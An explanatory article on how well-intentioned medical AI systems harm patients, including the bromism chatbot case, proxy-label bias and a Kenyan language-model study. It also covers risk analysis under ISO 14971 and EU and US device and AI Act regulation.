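# How well-intentioned AI systems harm patients and users, and how lifecycle regulation tries to catch it

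## How a system built to help can injure people

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) systems read scans, estimate patients' risks, draft clinical notes and answer health questions from the public. Their makers intend them to help, but some injure people. Lifecycle regulation tries to catch those injuries by overseeing a system from design through use to withdrawal, instead of inspecting it once before sale.

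*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one such injury. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide that he bought online. Three months later he went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate, and he spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. His doctors never saw the chat log, so they don't know exactly what he read. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, one of two versions he may have used, what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

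The harms described here are unintended. They differ from misuse, in which someone uses a system to cheat or injure others, and from deliberate attack, in which an outsider tampers with the system or feeds it poisoned inputs. *Trustworthy and ethical AI-enabled cardiovascular care*, a literature review, lists hacking and devices programmed to favour profit over patients alongside bad data and flawed algorithms. All of these can hurt patients, but they call for different defences. An attacker looks for the one input that breaks a system, so measuring its error rate on ordinary patients gives little protection against attack.

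Unintentional harm from AI can be hard to distinguish from misuse. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported that, under OpenAI's terms, its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, so one could blame the man for how he used the chatbot. But people ask chatbots about food, and calling it misuse would not prevent the next case. In *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, de Kok suggested calling unintentional harm from AI in healthcare "AI-trogenic", after "iatrogenic", the word for injury caused by medical care.

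AI systems can also harm patients by delaying or denying care. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful spinal condition. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, refused him a steroid injection three times under a pilot program that uses AI to cut wasteful treatment. Magnuson did not learn that AI had made the decision until the third refusal.

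### How a model learns

A predictive model estimates one thing about a patient, such as the chance of dying within 30 days. Its developers start with the records of past patients. Each record contains inputs (age, blood pressure, test results) and a label, the recorded answer that the model should reproduce, such as whether the patient died. The developers also choose an objective, a formula that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. A common one for yes-or-no labels assigns a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a patient died, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model had predicted a 90% risk of death, and about 2.3 if it had predicted 10%. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty.

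That procedure doesn't take the patient's good into account. The model learns any pattern that lowers the penalty, including patterns that doctors' own decisions left in the records. *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Beam and colleagues, 2022) retells a well-known example from 2015. Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat those at high risk and send the others home. The model learned that asthma lowered the risk, because pneumonia patients with asthma in the records had gone straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment improved their chances. The researchers noticed the problem in time, but a hospital that used the model to sort patients might have sent people with asthma home without the care they needed.

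A language model learns from text instead of labelled patient cases. In the first and largest part of its training, it learns to predict the next fragment of a passage. Developers then adjust it further, partly using people's ratings of its answers. Because it produces open-ended text, most of its replies have no recorded right answer, and evaluators have to judge them one at a time. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, contrast such models with older tools that follow hand-written rules. A language model can work from messy free-text notes and adapt to an unusual patient, which those older tools cannot do. It can also invent facts, and its training text comes largely from rich countries' health systems.

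### Measuring performance

In a hypothetical example, a model screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and raises an alarm whenever a patient's risk score passes a chosen threshold.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients who set off an alarm: 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients who don't: 810 of 900, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are correct: 80 of 170, or 47%. This last number affects staff most directly, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. In a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so its positive predictive value would fall to 14%.

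All three numbers change with the threshold, but *discrimination*, the ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones, does not. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it puts at 20% risk will turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But a patient whose true risk is 16% would then get a prediction of 8%, and a doctor who treats only patients above 10% would leave that patient untreated.

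### From hazard to harm

A wrong prediction is a hazard, a possible source of harm, and whether it causes harm depends on what people do next. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides the path from hazard to harm into five stages, which the pneumonia model illustrates. The first is an *upstream vulnerability*, here records shaped by an intensive-care policy. The vulnerability then appears in the *AI's behaviour* as a low risk score for someone with asthma. Next comes the *human and workflow response*, in which a doctor trusts the score, questions it or never looks at it. Someone then makes a *decision*, perhaps to send the patient home. The fifth stage is *harm*, when the patient gets worse for lack of treatment, but Caruana's team stopped the sequence near its start.

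Real events can skip stages or loop back, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge. For each stage, they propose a check, someone responsible for it, and a measure to track. For example, developers look for disagreement among labels before training, clinical leaders count how often staff follow wrong advice, and the clinic tracks its waiting times. The scheme is sensible, but nobody has yet tested prospectively whether it prevents injuries.

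A study of 16 clinics in Kenya gives unusual detail about what happens between harmful advice and patient injury. Clinicians there could press a button to get comments on their notes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to follow it fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result.

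That is reassuring, but the clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations and, by the researchers' count, on only 22% of the beneficial ones. The figure of 115 may, however, overstate the danger. One reviewer supplied 10 of the 37 cases rated as major concerns, and in many of the 37 the model accepted a mistake already in the clinician's notes rather than proposing a harmful step itself.

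People who are supposed to check AI outputs also miss errors. In London, a man was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-written summary of his record listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, neither of which he had. National Health Service (NHS) officials called it a one-off human error (Nolan, 2025). That may be true, but human checking was the safeguard, so we would expect its failure to appear as a human error.

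A correct output can also injure patients. If the specialist clinic in the table's example can see 100 referrals a month but the model sends it 170, and the clinic takes them in no particular order, it sees about 47 of the 80 ill patients on time. The other 33 wait, even though the model correctly flagged them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give this kind of overload as a reason not to judge safety by accuracy alone. How often any of this ends in injury is unknown, because incident reports don't include the number of patients exposed.

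### Three mechanisms, and where to catch them

Three mechanisms account for most of the harm described here. The first is the *proxy objective*, in which the model learns to predict a measurable stand-in for what matters. One algorithm that used spending in place of illness underestimated how ill Black patients were. The best time to catch a bad proxy is before training, when the maker writes down what the system is for and picks the label. Later tests can easily miss it, because developers usually compute sensitivity, AUC and calibration against that same label.

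*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. In the Kenyan clinics, GPT-4o flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal. Such a reading is unremarkable in Nairobi, which lies about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thin. Tests on patients and hospitals absent from the training data can expose this kind of error before release, as can a silent trial, in which a hospital runs the system on its current patients but hides the output from staff. Only monitoring can reveal drift, the shift that develops after release. Chen and colleagues point out that the system may itself cause drift, because once doctors rely on a prediction they treat patients differently, and the patterns the model learned stop holding.

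The overloaded specialist clinic is an example of the third mechanism, *deployment context*, which means everything around the system that changes the effect of its output. The bromide poisoning is probably another, since "bromide can replace chloride" is a tolerable answer to a question about cleaning products. Tests on stored records cannot find these problems because the records don't show how people react to the model. Makers and hospitals have to watch people use the system, first in rehearsals that include deliberately wrong advice and then in the early weeks of real use, when delays and extra work begin to appear. Incident reports catch some of the remaining problems, often after someone has been hurt.

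The mechanisms overlap. In the pneumonia model, death under the hospitals' existing care was a proxy for how dangerous the illness would be without that care. Using the model to decide who got intensive care would then have changed the care patients received, which is distribution shift.

### Why one approval is not enough

These checks, in order, form the lifecycle of a medical AI system. The maker states the intended use, lists the hazards, chooses what the system will predict, and tests it on unfamiliar patients. A regulator then authorises it, and a hospital fits it into daily work. From then on, the hospital and the maker monitor it, report injuries, and correct or withdraw it if necessary.

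In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices across their lifecycle. In the European Union (EU), medical device law requires independent "notified bodies" to certify all but the lowest-risk devices, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices.

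A single approval suits a product that doesn't change afterwards, but AI products often do. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis of FDA-authorised AI devices in radiology, in which 44.9% had received software updates. Systems that keep learning after release are even harder to regulate, as Chen and colleagues noted, because the version the regulator examined soon no longer exists. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, had already warned that safety practice worldwide had not adjusted to the possibility that clinical AI could harm patients.

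The evidence available at approval can also be limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices. The makers reported no safety assessment for 71.8% of them and no bias assessment for 91.3%. Some makers may have run tests they did not report, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device can't tell.

After the review of their 2024 records, the same Kenyan clinics took part in a randomised trial of a later version of the AI tool, with 9,691 patients. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days (2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without), and reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. This is about as strong as evidence on a medical language model gets. However, Sam Waton and Jishnu Das, who did not co-author the study, shared simulations with the team indicating that detecting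 modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, far more than the trial could enrol.

Medicine has faced this problem with drugs. Regulators continue to monitor a drug after approval because rare side effects appear only once large and varied populations take it. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* takes the first word of its title from Peter Embi, who proposed it in 2021 as a name for monitoring algorithms in the same way.

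The UK is now reconsidering its rules along these lines. The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose call for evidence drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, though they were not a random sample. The Commission's final report came out on 10 September 2026. According to Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare*, the recommendations include continuous real-world monitoring throughout a device's life. The government and the MHRA promised a formal response. Whether monitoring is compulsory matters because it costs money and may reveal problems, and Agweyu and colleagues, in their review of the Kenyan records,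 saw no clear reason why developers or clinics would do it unless a regulator required it.

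## Stating the intended use, listing the hazards and finding the risk class

The lifecycle of a medical AI system starts with a written statement of its intended use, in which the maker says what the system is for, which patients it is for, and who will use it. The maker then works out what could go wrong in that use, and regulators use the same statement to decide how closely to examine the system. A hypothetical sepsis alert shows how these steps connect. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delays in treatment can be fatal.

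### Writing the intended use

A maker might write that the alert "helps clinicians manage patients at risk of deterioration". That sounds reasonable, but nobody could design a test that it would fail. A better statement names the condition, the population, the user, the setting and the action that follows:

> The software estimates the risk that an adult on a general hospital ward will develop sepsis within six hours. When the risk passes a set threshold, it alerts the patient's nurse, who examines the patient within 30 minutes and decides whether to call a doctor. It does not rule out sepsis. It is not for pregnant patients or for intensive care.

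Each of these details brings out a hazard that the vague version hides.

| Element | Precise statement | Hazard hidden by the vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Sepsis | Staff take silence to mean that nothing else is wrong either, such as internal bleeding |
| Population | Adults who are not pregnant | Pregnancy raises the normal heart rate and white cell count, so the score misleads |
| User | The patient's own nurse | The alert reaches someone who doesn't know the patient |
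| Setting | General ward | Ward staff measure vital signs every few hours, so a model built on intensive-care data works from old readings |
| Action | Examine within 30 minutes | Everyone assumes that someone else will respond |

An exclusion protects patients only if something enforces it. If the software still scores pregnant patients, nurses will see the scores and some will act on them, whatever the manual says. The maker could instead have the software check the record for pregnancy and show no score for those patients.

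### From hazard to remaining risk

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and regulators in the United States and the EU accept it as a way to meet their requirements. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the maker has to write down its own criteria, within legal limits, before starting the analysis.

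For the sepsis alert, one *hazard* is a falsely low risk score. The maker next describes a *sequence of events* through which that score could hurt someone. A laboratory result arrives late, so the software calculates the score without it. The score stays below the threshold and no alert sounds. The nurse, who had been uneasy about the patient, finds the silence reassuring and doesn't call a doctor. The patient now has untreated sepsis. The standard calls this a *hazardous situation*, meaning circumstances that expose someone to a hazard. The *harm* is the injury caused by the delay, and its *severity* gets the highest grade because the patient could die.

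The *probability* of harm has two parts. *P*₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and *P*₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm:

*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂

Suppose that 3% of patients on these wards develop sepsis, that the software misses 20% of them, and that in a quarter of those misses the staff start treatment late because they received no alert. Then *P*₁ is 0.03 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0015, or 150 in every 100,000 admissions. If one delay in ten causes death or lasting injury, *P*₂ is 0.10 and *P* is 15 in 100,000. The maker's own limit for harm this severe is 5 in 100,000, so the alert needs *risk controls*.

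ISO 14971 ranks safer design as the preferred control, followed by protective measures and then warnings and training. The maker could redesign the software to show "no score" instead of a low number when a result is missing. It could also add a reminder for nurses to check those patients by hand, and train staff not to draw conclusions from the absence of an alert. Suppose these changes cut the misses to 12% and late treatment to one in ten misses.

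| | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Patient develops sepsis | 3% | 3% |
| Software misses it | 20% | 12% |
| Staff rely on the silence | 25% | 10% |
| *P*₁, hazardous situation | 150 per 100,000 | 36 per 100,000 |
| *P*₂, harm once it arises | 10% | 10% |
| *P*, harm | 15 per 100,000 | 3.6 per 100,000 |

The *remaining risk* (the standard calls it residual risk) is now within the limit. If it were still too high and no further control were practicable, the maker could go ahead only by showing that the benefits outweigh the risk.

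The maker also has to ask whether the controls have created new hazards. Checking patients by hand takes nurses away from other work. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more cases but also produce more false alarms, which can lead to harm too. Suppose the alert sounds for 5% of the patients without sepsis, and doctors give a fifth of these wrongly flagged patients antibiotics they don't need. That hazardous situation arises in 970 of every 100,000 admissions, far more often than missed cases do. But if only one in 2,000 of the patients given unnecessary antibiotics has a life-threatening allergic reaction, the probability of that harm is about 0.5 in 100,000 admissions. False alarms would look like the bigger danger if the maker compared only how often each hazardous situation arises. The maker repeats this analysis for every hazard it can think of and then judges all the remaining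 risks together.

### Failures that resist estimates

The figure of 3.6 depends on a guess that staff will rely on the alert's silence in 10% of misses. If they do so in 30%, the risk rises to about 11 in 100,000 and the alert fails the maker's test. Relying on the silence is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, and the maker can't tell from stored records how common it will be.

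Distribution shift causes a similar problem. The 12% miss rate comes from particular hospitals in particular years, and the next hospital may measure temperature less often or treat older patients. A bad proxy is worse because it can make the miss rate come out too low. If the label for sepsis is "a doctor prescribed antibiotics", a patient whose sepsis every doctor overlooked counts as healthy.

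Software failures also tend to come in clusters. Engineers can run a hundred infusion pumps until they break and calculate a failure rate, because the parts wear out more or less independently. But if a laboratory changes the units it reports a test in, a sepsis alert that relies on that test may go wrong for every patient in the hospital on the same morning. An average annual failure rate hides such clusters. Makers of language models can't list all the possible outputs, so they can't assign a probability to every possible failure.

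When a maker can't estimate a probability, ISO 14971 has it list the possible consequences and decide on controls from those. A related standard for medical software, IEC 62304, goes further by having makers decide how rigorously to develop the software on the assumption that it will fail. In the sepsis example, that means setting the miss rate to 100%. Even if staff rely on the software's silence only 10% of the time, the risk becomes 30 in 100,000, six times the limit. Wards therefore need a safeguard that works without the software, such as regular checks by nurses. But the assumption can't help a maker choose between two versions of a model, because under it both are certain to fail.

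### One alert under four schemes

Regulators sort devices into risk classes, which determine how much evidence a maker needs and who checks it. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a scheme for software. It assigns a category from I (lowest) to IV based on how serious the patient's situation is and what the software's output does. The output may treat or diagnose, "drive" care by guiding the next step, or only inform. EU guidance matches these categories to the EU's device classes, which are I, IIa, IIb and III.

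| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
| Not serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

Sepsis is a critical condition, and the alert drives care by prompting a nurse to examine the patient, so the software belongs in category III. If the maker had written "diagnoses sepsis" in the intended use, the same code would belong in category IV.

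The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as elastic bandages, most of which reach the market without an FDA review. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", which are requirements for that particular type of device. Class III includes implanted pacemakers and needs the most evidence. The class largely determines the route to authorisation. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool from the company Prenosis, and assigned software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis to class II. The invented alert would probably be in class II too. A missed case can kill, but that doesn't automatically put a device in class III, because the FDA also considers whether special controls are enough to keep it reasonably safe.

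In the EU, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation governs software. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy that reproduces the text, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Read literally, the rule puts the sepsis alert in class III, but the EU guidance puts it in IIb, as the table shows. A notified body has to assess it in either class.

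That assessment also triggers the AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by listed EU laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs assessment by an outside body. The sepsis alert meets both conditions, so its maker takes on further duties covering training data, human oversight, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some class I devices, which makers certify themselves, may fall outside the high-risk category. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, reported that the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 with examples of what counts as high-risk and took comments until 23 July.

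### The delay and the proposed reform

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but on 7 May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to delay them until 2 August 2028. The negotiators also agreed to keep medical devices under those duties, although Parliament had wanted to move the requirements into device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the industry's trade association, attributes the outcome to the Council.

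The deal is now law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dates from 8 July and took effect on 27 July. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under a grace period described in the preamble, makers with a system already on the market when the duties start can keep selling the same model without meeting them until they change its design significantly. That gives makers a reason to launch before August 2028 and then put off improvements.

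Medical devices may still leave the high-risk regime. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move them to Section B of the AI Act's list. Systems in Section B keep the name "high-risk", but almost none of the Act's duties apply to them directly. The reform is a separate bill, so the July regulation didn't end it. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), shows that several governments supported limiting the AI Act for devices. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December 2026. That day *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German association of testing companies, TÜV-Verband, warned of fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association's members earn money from such checks, so the warning should be read with some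 caution.

Parliament has not yet adopted its position. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text. In June, the full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027. The two institutions would then have to agree on a final text. Until they do, makers should plan for August 2028.

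The same bill would rewrite Rule 11, and lawyers disagree about the effect. Gleiss Lutz calls the new wording a fundamental change that makes class I the general starting point for medical software. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and expects almost all such software to stay in class IIa or above. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), use in "serious" or "critical" situations would put software in a higher class, so the sepsis alert would probably stay in its current class. Even COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, from an industry association, objects that terms such as "inform" and "drive" are too open to interpretation.

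Software that the rewrite moves to class I no longer needs a notified body, so it no longer meets the AI Act's second condition for being high-risk. Some medical AI could therefore fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements even if Parliament insists on keeping devices under the Act.

### Does the AI Act duplicate device law?

MedTech Europe argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that a second layer of regulation adds cost and delays patients' access to new technology. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists find cancer. The software's maker must already prove that it works clinically, manage its risks throughout its life and monitor it after sale. The association argues that a separate assessment of the AI component would repeat all this without adding a useful safety check.

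The AI Act doesn't require a separate assessment. BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), a joint letter from groups representing consumers, doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and others, points out that makers can use one set of technical documents, one declaration of conformity and the existing system for reporting health incidents. The same notified body can check compliance with both sets of rules. The July regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where AI Act duties can be limited because device law already gives equal protection. That procedure can remove redundant duties while keeping the rest.

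The critics' best argument is that device law focuses on makers and puts no comparable obligations on hospitals that use AI, as three legal scholars note in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). The AI Act requires those hospitals to monitor the system and use it appropriately. In the sepsis example, whether the alert passed depended on how often staff relied on the absence of an alert, which the hospital influences more than the maker does. The scholars add that device law doesn't fully address biased training data or unequal results across groups of patients.

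The industry's complaint is still partly justified. Two overlapping laws take effort to reconcile, and nobody has measured whether the AI Act's duties prevent injuries, because they don't apply yet. A single law could work if it contained the same protections. The Commission's proposal leaves most of them to later legislation, so the German Medical Association (2026) asks that devices stay under the AI Act until the replacement rules are in force. Legislators took a similar precaution when machinery moved to Section B in July. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

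### What escapes device review

Some software that influences care never gets a risk class because the law doesn't treat it as a device. In the United States, a 2016 law excludes certain *clinical decision support*, which is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. To be excluded, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

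The FDA loosened its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Software that offers a single recommendation had previously counted as a device. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The sepsis alert would still be a device, because a nurse responding to an emergency has little time to examine the reasoning behind a score. A program that shows a doctor the relevant sepsis guideline, with its sources, could escape review. In the EU, software that uses the patient's data to recommend a treatment would normally be in class IIa at least, so a product that no American regulator examines may still need assessment by a notified body there.

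The exclusion assumes that professionals who can check a recommendation will catch the bad ones, which the clinicians in Kenya often failed to do.

*General wellness* products avoid device rules in a different way. If a product is low-risk and promotes a healthy lifestyle, as a sleep tracker does, the FDA doesn't examine whether it is a device or enforce device rules against it. In July 2025 the agency warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was a medical device. Whoop called it a wellness tool, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. New guidance in January 2026 softened that position by allowing a non-invasive wearable to estimate blood pressure as a wellness product if its maker intends the readings only for wellness and meets other conditions, such as not prompting specific medical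 treatment. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure could still see a falsely normal reading and decide not to visit a doctor.

### Classifying by stated purpose

All these categories depend heavily on the maker's stated purpose for the product, even though injuries depend on how people use it. Makers therefore have a reason to describe their products modestly. The July regulation takes the same approach to AI components inside larger products. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks. A component can still count as safety-related if its failure would endanger people, so a maker can't avoid the category by wording alone.

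It makes sense to start from a stated purpose, because a regulator needs a definite claim to test and no maker can run trials for every use that someone might invent. Regulators don't have to take the statement at face value. EU law counts advertising as evidence of purpose, and the FDA can infer intent from a product's design and marketing. Under American rules, however, a maker's knowledge that doctors use its device in some other way doesn't by itself establish a new intended use. The EU's proposed reform would let authorities review devices already on the market that they think are in the wrong class, according to Osborne Clarke (2026).

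ISO 14971 also helps, because makers must analyse reasonably foreseeable misuse along with the intended use. If nurses are likely to treat silence as an all-clear, the maker must address that even though the manual forbids it. But this duty applies only once a product counts as a device. In the bromide case, the chatbot's disclaimer helped keep it outside the rules that would have required its maker to plan for questions about diet and health.

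So the objection is stronger at the boundary of device law than inside it. Legislators could draw that boundary differently. The July regulation bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards. Applying that test to health would be harder, because health questions are a foreseeable use of every general chatbot and many of the answers are helpful. A broad rule would turn all chatbots into medical devices. A narrower rule might cover particular outputs, such as drug doses or advice to stop taking a medicine.

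Before buying the sepsis alert, a hospital can compare the stated intended use with its own plans, without waiting for new law. If it plans to run the alert on its maternity ward and the intended use doesn't include that ward, neither the maker's hazard analysis nor the risk class covers that use.

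## Choosing what the system predicts or optimises

Once a maker has stated what a system is for, its developers have to turn that purpose into something a computer can predict. A hospital may want to find patients with complex health needs, but its databases don't record need directly. They record bills, diagnoses, test results and dates of death, so the developers have to choose a label from these, which is usually only a proxy for need.

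In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide based on work with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an algorithm can fail a group of patients. It may have the right target but perform worse for that group, as pulse oximeters, the sensors that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, do for Black patients, or it may have the wrong target. In their experience, wrong targets are far more common, and the usual accuracy checks don't reveal them.

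### Why accuracy can make things worse

Call the true quantity *T*, the proxy *P*, and the difference between them *e*, so that *P* = *T* + *e*. A model trained on *P* learns to predict the average of *P* among patients with the same inputs, *x*. Writing E for "average", that is:

E[*P* | *x*] = E[*T* | *x*] + E[*e* | *x*]

If the errors are random, like typing mistakes in bills, they cancel out and the last term is zero. But if the proxy is too low for one group, or for people in certain circumstances, and the inputs help identify those people, the model learns the error too. More data and a better algorithm then make its predictions match *P* more closely, including where *P* is wrong.

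A health system might want to give extra help to the patients who need the most care, and find them by predicting next year's spending. Suppose that treating each chronic illness properly costs $2,000 a year. Patient A has four illnesses and gets full treatment, which costs $8,000. Patient B has five, and full treatment would cost $10,000, but B lives two bus rides from the clinic and misses a fifth of it. B therefore also costs $8,000, and *e* is −$2,000. A perfect model of spending would give both patients the same score, although B is sicker and already misses some care. A simpler model that used only the number of illnesses would rank B first. Adding B's address to that simpler model would improve its spending predictions but make it worse at identifying need.

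*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that when a model is trained on a proxy, adding a variable can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. Developers often include every variable they have because they assume extra information can't hurt. That is true if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. It can be false if, among people who are alike in the model's other inputs, the variable goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. The paper's main example is policing. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests may therefore predict crime better if it leaves out neighbourhood.

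The medical equivalent is two patients with the same recorded diagnoses, one of whom lives far from any clinic. That patient probably has more undiagnosed illness but will probably cost less. Developers can't calculate how a variable relates to something nobody recorded, so they have to infer the relationship from how the records were made.

### The algorithm that ranked patients by cost

A widely used commercial algorithm had the flaw shown in the two-patient example. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained its inputs, scores and objective, which outside researchers rarely see. US health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for care management programs, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. This one was trained to predict a patient's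 total medical spending in the following year from the previous year's insurance claims, excluding race.

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared the health of those with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers assessed severity from measurements such as blood tests, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses can't easily explain that gap.

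Yet the algorithm passed the usual test, because it predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treated Black patients.

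To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Any real model would probably achieve less, because it would have to predict illnesses that the simulation was given. In a second, more realistic experiment, they trained three new models that differed only in their label, then tested them on patients held back from training. One label was "avoidable" spending, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

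| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the system to predict illness instead of total spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The group also had more illness overall and accounted for almost as much avoidable spending, so a health system that wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by switching.

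Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have made this 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the maker, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker together tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build a better version into a future release.

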